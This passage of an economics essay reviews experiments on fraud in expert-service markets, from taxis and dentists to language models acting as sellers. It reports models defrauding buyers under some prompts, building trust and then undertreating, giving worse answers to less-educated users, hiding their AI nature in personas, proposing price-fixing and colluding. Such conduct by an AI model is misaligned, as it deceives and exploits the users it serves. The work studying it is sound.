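Reputation could have looked weaker than it is because, unlike in real markets, buyers could not see how a seller had treated other people and prices were always free to fall. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports an experiment with 320 participants that varied both conditions. The markets had the same costs and values but neither liability nor verifiability, and buyers could always choose their seller. In some markets the sellers set prices, and in others the experimenters fixed them at 4 and 8 for the first nine periods. Buyers saw either only their own history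 with each seller or every buyer's history.

Undertreatment and overcharging were both more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. A reputation is worth protecting only if honest service earns a decent margin, and at the fixed prices a seller who treated a serious problem properly still made 2 points. Mimra and colleagues also found that price competition let sellers recover from cheating. Sellers who had undertreated posted lower prices in later periods, and the buyers they had undertreated were more willing to return than when prices were fixed.

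Showing buyers everyone's history did not reliably help. When histories were public, undertreatment was somewhat lower with fixed prices and somewhat higher with price competition, but neither difference was significant. Under price competition, overcharging was significantly higher with public histories than with private ones. Mimra and colleagues think the extra information made price competition fiercer, which left sellers with even less reason to provide good service.

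Price competition can weaken reputation even when buyers can judge what they got. Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, found that price competition lowered efficiency because buyers gave too little attention to sellers' reputations for quality. Mimra and colleagues report differences in fraud and efficiency about twice as large as those in the experience-goods experiment. Dulleck and colleagues found that reputation had weaker effects than in experiments on experience goods, and suggest that a good reputation is worth less where cheating can go unnoticed.

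### Car mechanics as sellers

Students playing a game for a few euros may not behave like people who sell repairs for a living. In *Car Mechanics in the Lab*, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2014) therefore ran the experiment with 96 apprentice mechanics at a vocational school in Innsbruck. The apprentices, all employed at garages and in their third or fourth year of training, played the sellers, and university students played the buyers. Beck and colleagues compared the mechanics with 140 student sellers from the original experiment, in the conditions without competition or reputation.

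| | No safeguard | Liability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: mechanics | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Trade: students | 45% | 82% | 50% |
| Efficiency: mechanics | 11% | 62% | 13% |
| Efficiency: students | 18% | 84% | 16% |
| Overtreatment: mechanics | 20% | 11% | 25% |
| Overtreatment: students | 6% | 2% | 5% |

As with the students, liability raised trade and efficiency among the mechanics, and verifiability did not. The mechanics posted equal mark-ups in 13% of cases, more often than the students did, but then supplied the wrong service 42% of the time.

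The mechanics also overtreated far more than the students, even where it cost them money. With no safeguard, or with liability alone, a seller who overtreats loses 4 points that he could have kept by overcharging. Beck and colleagues think that the mechanics brought a habit from work. Garage customers notice an insufficient repair and complain, but they rarely detect an unnecessary one, so doing too much is safer for the mechanic than doing too little. The mechanics overtreated less in later periods, which is consistent with a habit that fades once it becomes unprofitable. But they also differed from the students in education and background, and the experiment cannot rule out that these differences played a part.

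If the explanation is right, it matters for language models, which also carry habits from training into situations where those habits no longer make sense. The overtreatment also makes the results on liability less encouraging. It directly wasted only about 5% of the possible gains in the liability condition, but buyers traded less with mechanics than with students, and Beck and colleagues suspect that the overtreatment was the reason.

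### Lying and uncertain diagnosis

In these experiments, a seller cheated by choosing a service and a price, without having to lie to the buyer. Many people dislike lying even when it pays, so sellers who must state a diagnosis might be more honest. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) tested such a market in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*. The expert sees a diagnosis, tells the customer whether she needs the basic or the sophisticated solution, and names a price, which she can refuse. A heavy penalty for leaving a serious problem unsolved acts as liability. The customer never learns whether the expert lied, so only his conscience can stop him from lying.

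When the diagnosis showed a mild problem, about 60% of experts exaggerated it. Only 5.45% were honest throughout, even when honesty cost them money. Customers accepted about 80% of the high-price offers but were less likely to accept as the price rose. They still came out ahead on average, because the experts did solve their problems and the customers' power to refuse limited what experts could charge.

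In this experiment, a mild problem could also be misdiagnosed as serious. Suppose that a third of problems are serious and a fifth of the mild ones are misdiagnosed. When an honest expert recommends the sophisticated solution, the problem is then serious 71% of the time. If experts also exaggerate 60% of the problems they recognize as mild, the figure falls to about 42%. The customer cannot tell lies from errors, so the errors make lying harder to detect. In theory this should encourage more lying, but Vranceanu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that looked for such an effect and did not find it.

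Experts may be more likely to follow their conscience after making a promise. Vranceanu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which experts who promised fair treatment were less likely to deceive their customers.

Uncertainty also changes which prices keep an expert honest. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, ran a market with 576 participants in which the diagnosis was either always right or right 70% of the time. In another condition, experts could pay for more accuracy. Of the customers' problems, 40% were serious. The cheap service cost the expert 20 and the expensive one cost 60, and experts had to pay 50 in compensation to any customer they undertreated.

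If an expert's diagnosis is 70% accurate and points to a minor problem, there is still a 22% chance that the problem is serious. He therefore expects to pay about 11 in compensation, on average, if he supplies the cheap service. With a mark-up of 40 on either service, he earns about 29 by following his diagnosis and a certain 40 by supplying the expensive service, so equal mark-ups now reward overtreatment. If the mark-up on the expensive service is only 20, he does better by following his diagnosis. This is also true when the diagnosis points to a serious problem, because the expected compensation then rises to about 30 and the cheap service earns him about 10 rather than 20.

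The experts responded to these incentives, though less sharply than purely selfish experts would have. They followed the diagnosis 84% of the time when the cheap service had the larger mark-up, 73% when the mark-ups were equal, and 64% when the expensive service had the larger one. When the diagnosis was unreliable, experts followed it less often, 70% of the time against 77%, and buyers were less willing to trade. When experts could choose how accurate the diagnosis would be, those who had shown more concern for others in a test a week earlier were more likely to invest in accuracy.

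An AI assistant that loses points for wrong answers faces a similar calculation. If it is unsure how hard a tenant's question about her lease is, the safe choice is to write nine paragraphs and refer her to a solicitor, unless a short correct answer earns more points.

### How far the results carry

Overtreatment was rare among the student sellers, yet it seems to be the larger problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues offer several reasons. Their sellers set their own prices and hardly ever gave the expensive service the larger mark-up, whereas doctors often work with prices set by someone else. Insurance makes patients less worried about unnecessary treatment. The sellers also always knew exactly what the buyer needed, while doctors can be wrong and patients can sue them, which gives them reason to overtreat. Undercover studies of garages and taxis, and later experiments with language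 models in the same market, avoid some but not all of these limits.

The liability in the experiment was also stronger than any court could provide. Real customers have to prove that a service failed, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that this can be impossible for something like pain, which a patient cannot show to a judge. Even when the failure is plain, the customer's own behaviour may have caused it. In the laboratory, the seller could not undertreat, so nobody had to sue. The 84% efficiency therefore shows what liability can achieve when enforcement is perfect and free.

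The software could enforce liability because it had drawn each buyer's problem at random and so had a record of which service she needed, but no such record exists for the designer's non-compete clause.

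## Field experiments: whom experts cheat, and when

To catch real experts cheating, researchers also need to know what each customer needed, so they usually create the problem themselves. For example, they disable a working computer and send people posing as ordinary customers to have it repaired. Because they know exactly what is wrong with it, they can recognize any unnecessary repair.

### Telling fraud from incompetence

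A garage may make an unnecessary repair honestly, because it misread the fault or expected the part to fail soon. Henry Schneider, who took a car with planted defects to garages, acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence.

One remedy is to pick a job that a competent expert can hardly get wrong. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (*What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, 2013) chose taxi rides in Athens partly for this reason. Passengers notice if they have not arrived, so undertreatment rarely occurs. An unnecessary detour is overtreatment, and a fare higher than the tariff allows for the route is overcharging.

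The other remedy is to give every expert the same problem and change one thing about the customer. A mechanic's incompetence would affect all customers alike, so it cannot explain a rise in bills when customers mention that they are insured. But the comparison cannot show how much of the bad service common to both groups of customers was deliberate.

### Three passengers in Athens

Balafoutas and colleagues sent three men in their late twenties to the same taxi stand, a minute or two apart, to ask for the same destination. Each carried a small GPS logger that recorded his route. They differed in what they seemed to know:

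| Passenger | Speaks | Says he doesn't know the city | Seems to know the route | Seems to know the fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Greek | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greek visitor | Greek | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreigner | English | Yes | No | No |

The Greek visitor seems to know the fares because the same tariff applies all over Greece. The researchers compared each route with the shortest in its group of three, and each fare with the correct fare for the distance and time driven.

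Over 348 rides, drivers cheated passengers according to what the passengers appeared not to know. They took both foreign and Greek visitors on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. An inflated bill cost the passenger about €3 extra, or 25% of the fare, while detours cost less than €1 on average. Some drivers may have overcharged foreigners because they disliked them, rather than because foreigners didn't know the fares, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives. Dislike of foreigners cannot explain the detours, because drivers took Greek visitors on them too.

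Some passengers wore a suit and carried a briefcase, while others wore casual clothes and carried a backpack. This made no difference to how much drivers cheated them. Fong's model predicts that experts will target customers who value the service highly, but a suit is only a rough sign of that.

Most drivers charged the right fare, including on 77% of rides with foreigners. They did so even though Athens has about 14,000 taxis, so a driver would probably never meet the same passenger again, and he kept every extra euro he charged. The student sellers whom Dulleck and colleagues studied overcharged 88% of the time when nothing prevented it. The drivers may have had stronger scruples, but they also had more to fear, because their fares follow a public tariff and a driver could in principle lose his licence over a complaint. They were less honest about routes than about bills. According to Balafoutas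 and Kerschbamer, about 45% took at least a short detour, though some of them may have chosen a longer road innocently.

Seeming knowledgeable also protects people who buy financial products. Anagol and colleagues (2017), in a study reviewed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, sent trained customers to ask life insurance agents in India for advice. The agents often recommended products that paid them high commissions, and the share of suitable recommendations was as low as 5%. Customers who seemed to understand insurance got better advice.

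Bucher-Koenen and Koenen (2015) suggest that advisers have to make better recommendations to clients who could find a decent investment on their own, because those clients can walk away from bad advice. Using survey data from German households, they found that people who appeared to know less about finance, in particular women and people without a university education, received worse advice. Unlike scripted visits, survey data cannot rule out that other differences between these clients explain the result.

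### When someone else pays

People take less care over costs that someone else bears, which economists call moral hazard. An employee on a business trip, for example, has little reason to worry about the taxi fare. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) asked whether sellers take advantage of this through second-degree moral hazard, in which a seller supplies or charges more because they expect the customer not to care about the cost.

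They tested this in Athens with two men and two women, who again took taxis along the same route a minute or two apart. All four spoke Greek, said they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. Two added that they needed it to claim the fare back from their employer. Taxis printed receipts automatically, so the request alone should not have affected the driver.

In the full study of 400 rides, drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of the others. The passengers followed a script, so carelessness about the fare could not have caused the difference. Drivers did not take detours more often when the employer was paying, probably because an employer refunds the fare but not the lost time, so even a passenger who does not care about the bill may object to a long ride.

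The 20% is much higher than the 6% for Greek speakers in the first taxi study, so the level of fraud in one study is a poor guide to the level in another, even in the same city. The effect of adding one sentence to a script is better evidence, because the two groups of passengers differ only in that sentence.

Computer repairs show a larger effect. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one memory module in each. The computers would not start and displayed an error message that any repairer should have understood. Undercover customers took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of the computer repair shops in Austria. Some asked for a bill, and others said they needed the bill for an insurance claim. The average price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it.

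The researchers then had their university's IT department inspect the computers. About €40 of the extra €59 was for working time. Shops charged insured customers for about half an hour more, although the whole repair takes only 10 to 15 minutes. The rest came from unnecessary parts and work, which the inspectors found only when the customer had mentioned insurance. When the researchers asked 15 repair shops to explain such differences, most chose the answer that insured customers care less about costs because someone else is paying.

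A doctor may also prescribe a more expensive drug to an insured patient because she thinks it is better and knows that he will not have to pay for it. Lu (2014) separated this motive from greed in an experiment with doctors in Chinese hospitals. The doctors heard that a patient was either insured or uninsured, and that he would buy the drugs either at the hospital, which earned the doctor a share of the price, or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while those who expected nothing treated both alike. Doctors who only wanted to help the patient would have prescribed more expensive drugs to the insured whether or not they expected a share.

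Customers would not necessarily be better off without insurance. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) compared insured and uninsured customers in a laboratory market where diagnoses could be wrong. Insurance made experts less likely to supply the right service and less willing to pay for an accurate diagnosis. But insured customers bought more often, and the gain from these extra purchases outweighed the losses from worse service.

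An employee whose company pays for an AI assistant by the token is in a similar position to the passenger with the receipt. She may not mind a needlessly long answer, because the bill goes to someone else.

### Dentists with time to spare

Fraud is harder to separate from honest error in medicine. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich, with the same X-ray each time. He had a small patch of decay confined to the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed.

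Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They each proposed between one and six, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they picked 13 different teeth. This disagreement suggests that some of them misread the X-ray, though a dentist who only wanted to sell a filling might have chosen a tooth arbitrarily.

Dentists with free time were more likely to recommend unnecessary work. The average wait for an appointment was 6.2 working days with dentists who recommended such work and 9.8 with those who did not. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. This supports Dulleck and Kerschbamer's half-serious advice to choose an expert with a long queue. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference.

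The researchers did not assign the waiting times, however, so busy dentists may be better dentists. Gottschalk and colleagues reply that patients cannot detect overtreatment, so they cannot have left the dishonest dentists for the honest ones. But careful dentists may also be friendlier or more punctual, which patients do notice.

Dentists also differed in whether they displayed their price level in the practice, which patients could see for themselves. Swiss dentists must display it, but only 39% of those in the study did. After allowing for other differences, those who did were about 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to recommend an unnecessary filling. This is probably because dentists who follow a rule that patients can check also tend to follow the treatment guidelines, which patients cannot check. Displaying a price probably does not itself make a dentist honest.

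The patient also varied his clothes and accessories. On ordinary visits, dentists recommended fewer unnecessary fillings when he looked better off. This would make sense if they took signs of status as signs of education, though it would be odd if they targeted people who can afford to pay. Gottschalk and colleagues say only that the role of status is complex.

### Clients who arrive with a diagnosis

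If experts exploit ignorance, a client might protect herself by reading about her problem first and saying so. This worked in a study of Chinese hospitals by Currie and colleagues (2011), where patients with flu-like symptoms got antibiotics 64% of the time, but only 39% if they showed that they knew when antibiotics were inappropriate. On some visits, the patient in Zurich told the dentist that he had uploaded his X-ray to an online platform and was waiting for its opinion, but this had no significant effect on the recommendations.

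In computer repairs, sharing a diagnosis could even backfire. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) loosened the memory modules in working laptops and sent the laptops to repair shops in Germany. The laptops then gave a distinctive beep, for which a web page listed two possible causes, a memory problem and a more serious fault in the main board. Some customers emailed the shop the correct guess, some emailed the wrong one, and some offered no guess. Other people dropped off the laptops without knowing what the emails said, so the result could not depend on how confident they acted. The shops fixed 98% of the laptops, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the prices.

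Customers who guessed the cause correctly paid hardly any less, while those who guessed wrong paid roughly twice as much. Customers who named a price limit instead of a cause did no better. A limit of €50, about what a memory repair might cost, saved them little. A higher limit that matched the wrong guess more than doubled the average price, though the price stayed far below the limit.

A customer cannot tell whether her guess is right. Suppose that a correct guess changes nothing and a wrong one doubles the bill. If her guesses are right 80% of the time, she pays 20% more on average than if she had said nothing. With guesses from an AI assistant that is right 95% of the time, she would still pay 5% more. The assistant could help her in other ways, for example by explaining what a memory repair involves, so that she can question a bill for two hours' work.

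*Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (Schneider, Meub and Bizer, 2016) offers a theory of why a customer's pessimistic guess about her problem can cost her money. The expert always solves the problem but may recommend an expensive treatment for a minor one, and the customer can refuse. Suppose she accepts the expensive treatment only if there is at least an even chance that she needs it. Let α be her estimate, before the visit, of the probability that her problem is serious. If the expert exaggerates a share β of minor problems, expensive recommendations come from serious problems with probability α and from minor ones with probability (1 − α)β. She accepts as long as the second probability is no larger than the first, so the largest share he can exaggerate is β = α/(1 − α). If α is 0.2, he can exaggerate a quarter of minor problems. If she has read something alarming that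 raises α to 0.4, he can exaggerate two-thirds of them.

Their laboratory experiment mostly supported this. When customers received a rough signal about their problem, experts who could see it cheated those with bad news more often and those with good news less often. Customers with bad news ended up worse off. The signals still helped overall, because customers accepted more of the treatments they needed, but the gains went to the experts and to the customers with good news. Hiding the signals from the experts did not change how often they cheated, although the theory predicted that it would.

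So information seems to help most when it lets the client recognize a bad recommendation. The local in Athens could notice a detour, and the Chinese patients knew a general rule about antibiotics. But the computer owner with a guess about the main board could not judge what the shop told her, and she had revealed that she expected an expensive repair.

### Do language models serve some users worse?

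People often tell an AI assistant the kind of thing the visitors told the taxi drivers. The designer might mention that she knows nothing about law, or write in a way that shows English is not her first language. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether such details change the answers. They asked three language models the same questions about science and common misconceptions, but put a short invented biography of the user before each question.

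GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to do worse when the biography described a user with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures describe the models of 2024 rather than current ones.

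A gap like this resembles the results from Athens. The question stays the same and only how much the user appears to know changes, so the model's lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. But the taxi driver gained €3 by inflating the bill, and it is unclear what a model gains by giving a foreigner a wrong answer.

Other explanations do not involve any gain. Language models learn from human writing, in which poor answers may more often follow questions from people described as uneducated, and a model may reproduce that pattern. A model may also refuse unnecessarily when a user seems vulnerable. Some differences are not faults, since a beginner may need simpler words than a lawyer. But the beginner needs an equally accurate answer, so it is fairer to compare accuracy than wording.

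A more troubling possibility is that training rewarded the model for pleasing users who could not spot its mistakes. Researchers have shown that models trained on user feedback can learn to target gullible users. Lu's experiment suggests a way to tell these explanations apart, because it varied the doctor's incentive as well as the patient's insurance. A developer could reward one copy of a model for approval from people who cannot check its answers and another for correct answers, then give both the same questions with and without the biographies. If only the copy trained on approval gave less educated users worse answers, the reward would be the cause, as the doctor's share was in China. If both copies did so equally, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the text both were first trained on.

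## Language models as experts in experimental markets

Changing a model's reward means retraining it, but anyone can change its instructions. Erlei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, into the market of Dulleck and colleagues as a seller and varied one sentence in its instructions about what it should aim for. The model cheated every buyer it could under some versions of the sentence and treated most of them honestly under others.

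### The market and the four objectives

The costs, values and odds match the worked example. Four sellers post prices, and each of four buyers picks a seller or stays out and collects 1.6. They meet only once. Unlike in the original experiment, a seller without customers earns nothing, so sellers gain from even a small profit and the theory no longer predicts a collapse. Without safeguards, sellers should charge 3 and always supply the cheap service, which leaves buyers with 2 on average. Competition should drive prices to 3 and 7 under verifiability and to a uniform 5 under liability, and buyers would earn 5 in both cases.

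Erlei either gave the model no objective or told it to maximize its own payoff (self-interest), care only about fairness between itself and the buyer (fairness), or maximize their combined payoff (total payoff).

### Models trading with models

Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of objective and safeguard, with Claude playing the buyers as well. Every buyer approached a seller in the markets with liability, and none did in the markets without it.

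High prices were part of the reason buyers stayed out. With no safeguard, the sellers' high price was between 5 and 8, so a buyer who expected the cheap service at that price could at best break even. Staying out protected buyers from the self-interested sellers, who always planned to undertreat and overcharge, but it also made buyers miss good offers. Under verifiability, the total-payoff sellers posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave equal mark-ups, and planned to be honest. A buyer who accepted would have earned 4 on average, but buyers could not see the sellers' objective and none accepted.

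The same objective also led to different behaviour under different rules. Under verifiability, fairness sellers planned to leave half the serious problems unsolved. Under liability, they charged the honest price 98% of the time. Total-payoff sellers overcharged 92% of the time under liability, which is consistent with their objective because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

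These results are less firm than they look. All sellers with the same objective and safeguard posted the same prices, so forty markets provide little more evidence than one would.

### People buying from models

Erlei also recruited about 300 sellers and 305 buyers online in the United States. These sellers were much more honest than the self-interested model. Only 15% to 20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. They were also more honest than the students in the original experiment, who overcharged 79% of the time when they competed without safeguards. About half of the price lists under verifiability had equal mark-ups, compared with 4% among the students, yet verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. How bad the model looks therefore depends on which people it is compared with. Around 60% of recruits dropped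 out at the comprehension questions, so those who remained may not be typical.

About 600 other people then bought from Claude, knowing that the sellers were language models. Erlei tested three versions of the model, all with the self-interested objective. One had only the instructions in its prompt. The other two also had 300 results, either from markets between models or from markets between people.

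This table gives total income as a share of the maximum. A market without any trade still scores 27%, because each buyer collects 1.6.

| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| People buying from models | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |
| Models only | 27% | 27% | 100% |

With no safeguard, 44% to 50% of buyers approached a model, while 66% approached a human seller. Under liability, the gap disappeared. Buyers were right to distrust the model, and if anything they trusted it too much. Nearly half approached it even though, at its prices, they could expect to break even in one version and lose 2 in each of the other two.

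Liability ensured that buyers got good service, but not always at a good price. In two of the three versions, the model charged 8, and groups of four buyers earned a total of 7.6, compared with 10.1 when they bought from people.

The version with examples from human markets shows how a model can learn to attract trust without deserving it. Under verifiability, this version posted prices of 4 and 8, a popular choice among the human sellers, and 67% of buyers approached it, about the same share as approached people. It then gave every buyer the cheap service. The examples included sellers' prices and buyers' choices but not which service the sellers supplied, so the model could learn from them only what attracts customers. Reward models have a similar gap in their data because they learn only from raters' choices.

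### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the model-only markets with GPT-5.1, a later model from OpenAI. They ran 600 markets, 50 for each combination of objective and safeguard, and buyers and sellers met only once in each. Liability again brought every buyer into the market. GPT-5.1 also planned to defraud buyers when it had no objective or a self-interested one, but mostly did not when told to pursue fairness or total payoff.

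The buyers behaved differently, because GPT-5.1 looked at prices and ignored mark-ups. With no safeguard, buyers approached only the total-payoff sellers, who charged 2 and 6. Under verifiability, they all accepted prices of 4 and 7 from sellers with no objective, who earned more by undertreating them. They all refused prices of 5 and 9 from self-interested sellers, although those mark-ups were equal. (The refusal turned out to be wise, since these sellers planned to undertreat anyway.)

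Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per combination and no liability. Prices fell in the early rounds and most buyers entered. A seller with any customers usually served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two among the students. This table sets the share of serious problems that got the cheap service beside the students' results from the matching conditions, all with competition:

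| Seller | No safeguard | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, self-interest | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The sellers' objective mattered far more than any safeguard. Reputation had little effect on undertreatment, and its effect on overtreatment was inconsistent. Among sellers with a fairness objective, reputation raised the rate of planned overtreatment by about 22 percentage points when there was no other safeguard, but lowered it by about 29 points under verifiability.

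Total income per round, out of a possible 24, looks even less stable:

| Seller | No safeguard | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 14.3 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 14.6 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1, self-interest | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 22.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 21.7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.2 |

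(The students' totals include payments to sellers who stayed out of the market, which the models did not receive.)

Reputation appears to cut income by a third when sellers are self-interested and to raise it by more than a third when they have no objective. Much of this is probably due to chance differences in the problems buyers had. Self-interested sellers gave everyone the cheap service, with or without reputation. If half the problems are serious, that service creates 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 per trade, so a market with four buyers cannot average more than 12 per round. The income of 15.2 without reputation is possible only if about 69% of the problems were minor. In the markets with reputation, the calculated share of minor problems is about 47%.

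With an even mix of problems and the same amount of trade, the two incomes would have been about 10.1 and 10.8, so reputation would have made almost no difference. The same correction reverses the result for verifiability when sellers have no objective. Verifiability lowers income from 14.6 to 8.0 in the uncorrected figures, but raises it slightly, from about 10.7 to 11.9, in the corrected ones. These corrections are rough because luck may also have affected how often buyers came back.

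### How much the prompts explain

A model that cheats after being told to maximize its own payoff is following instructions. We learn more about the model when it cheats under prompts that gave it no objective, but even those prompts were not neutral. They told the model to find a strategy and stay in character, and reminded it that it would not meet the buyer again and had no legal obligation to solve her problem.

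Instructions to play a role can make models less honest. *Self Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs* describes a test of 16 models that played a neurosurgeon. They disclosed that they were AI 24% of the time. The rate fell to 14% when the prompt described the task as role-play and rose to 66% when the prompt included permission to answer honestly about their nature.

The model in these markets also worked for the seller. In the markets with human buyers, Erlei told it that a real person would receive the money it earned. An AI assistant is supposed to act for the user, so the experiments are better evidence about a garage's chatbot than about the assistant that the designer with the non-compete clause consulted. The results would apply to her assistant if the company behind it told it to put revenue first.

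The results may also depend on the model. Erlei found that several others, including GPT-4o and some Llama models, often failed to follow the logic of the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 are no longer current, and the closest experiments with newer models use different games. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries. When one side knew both sides' price limits, another model rated that side's honesty. The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying.

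Bluffing about price limits is milder than selling someone the wrong repair, since many people accept some of it. The training results are more relevant to AI assistants. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its bargaining profit. It got better prices, but its honesty rating fell, by up to 0.7 points when it played the seller, although deception was not part of the reward.

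Newer models have also tried to fix prices. In a simulated vending business described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor to propose coordinating prices.

A rule resembling liability reduced deception in another market of language models. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o sellers advertise low-quality products as high-quality ones. When only buyers' ratings restrained the sellers, about 46 of 357 sales were deceptive. The number fell to 14 of 462 when sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which they lost to any buyer who successfully challenged the claim. The deposits protected buyers less when the researchers simulated a price war. The protection also depended on buyers learning the true quality after purchase, which makes these products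 experience goods rather than credence goods.

### Showing buyers the objective

If the objective matters so much, buyers would benefit from knowing it. In an experiment by Erlei, about 300 human sellers could let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments. Most delegated to it, and the share who did was 6 to 9 percentage points higher when sellers could choose the model's objective. Self-interest and total payoff were the most popular objectives, and about 20% of those who delegated chose fairness. A small majority chose total payoff or fairness, both of which take the buyer's earnings into account.

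Then 610 buyers saw the prices of four sellers and which of them had delegated. Only some of the buyers could also see the model's objective. Total income, again as a share of the maximum, was:

| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chose the objective, buyers saw it | 74% | 72% | 94% |
| Seller chose the objective, buyers did not see it | 52% | 52% | 83% |
| Always self-interest, buyers saw it | 52% | 47% | 85% |
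| Always self-interest, buyers did not see it | 51% | 56% | 91% |

Without liability, showing buyers the chosen objective raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points. The differences under liability were not significant.

The gain came from buyers switching sellers. With no safeguard, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested model when objectives were hidden, probably because it posted the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objectives, only 11% did, while the share choosing a total-payoff model rose from 20% to 58%. Without disclosure, sellers who chose a considerate objective lost customers to cheaper, less honest competitors.

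Disclosure can protect buyers even when every model is self-interested. With no safeguard, disclosure reduced the share of buyers who traded from 70% to 56% and left efficiency about the same. But buyers' average earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1, as fewer buyers accepted a bad deal.

A disclosed objective, for example in the published instructions for a company's model, could therefore be a new institution alongside liability and verifiability. Unlike liability, it doesn't require anyone to establish afterwards which service the customer needed. That matters for the designer, who can't prove that her answer was wrong.

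However, companies may not want to disclose their models' objectives. With no safeguard, sellers earned most, 1.9 each, when their models were self-interested and buyers did not know it, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it. Under verifiability, disclosure was the more profitable of the two arrangements, at 1.5 against 0.9. Sellers may also be unable to sustain a considerate objective. In the 16-round markets without verifiability, Erlei and Meub's total-payoff sellers charged so little that they lost about one point per round.

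### Whether a stated objective can be trusted

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. A self-interested company can claim to care about its customers as easily as an honest one can. If every company makes the claim, buyers learn nothing from it. Erlei acknowledges that consumers will probably treat disclosed objectives as cheap talk unless regulation makes them credible.

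The experiment avoided this problem because the software showed buyers the model's actual objective. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick an objective just to impress buyers. The 20-point gain is what disclosure can achieve when nobody can lie about the objective, just as the laboratory results on liability depend on perfect enforcement.

An auditor could check that the published instructions are the ones the company uses, but instructions do not determine how a model behaves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a pricing experiment in which the competitive price was 1.47. Models prompted to maximize profit charged 1.67 on average, and 1.90 when the prompt also told them to avoid collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two prompts that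 did not mention collusion but still led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that emphasized long-run profit produced much higher prices than the one stating that lower prices can increase sales. A customer who read both prompts could easily have missed the difference.

Testing the model's behaviour would be more informative. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes having models play the same games as human subjects, then estimating from their choices how much weight they give to their own payoff, equality and other concerns. These estimates should predict what a model will do when the payoffs change. An auditor could also compare them with the company's published objective to see whether training had taught the model something its instructions do not mention.

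Such estimates depend on how the auditor asks. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that models' measured concern for others changed depending on whether the prompt asked them to choose for themselves or to predict other people's choices. The order of the options also seemed to matter. An auditor would have to repeat each game with many neutral rewordings, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) did when studying how models share money.

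The designer needs to know whether her assistant presents guesses as research, and even a reliable estimate of how a model divides money between players would not show that.

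## Do people who cannot check an answer prefer a confident one?

A language model that presents guesses as research may have learned to do so from the people who rated its answers. That suspicion rests on four premises:

1. Raters often cannot tell whether an answer is right.
2. When they cannot, they favour answers that are confident, fluent, long or agreeable.
3. Training passes this preference on to the model.
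4. The model then behaves the same way with real users.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, though a model could still learn overconfidence from another source, such as its initial training text. The first two premises are about raters, so researchers can test them without training an assistant.

### What raters miss

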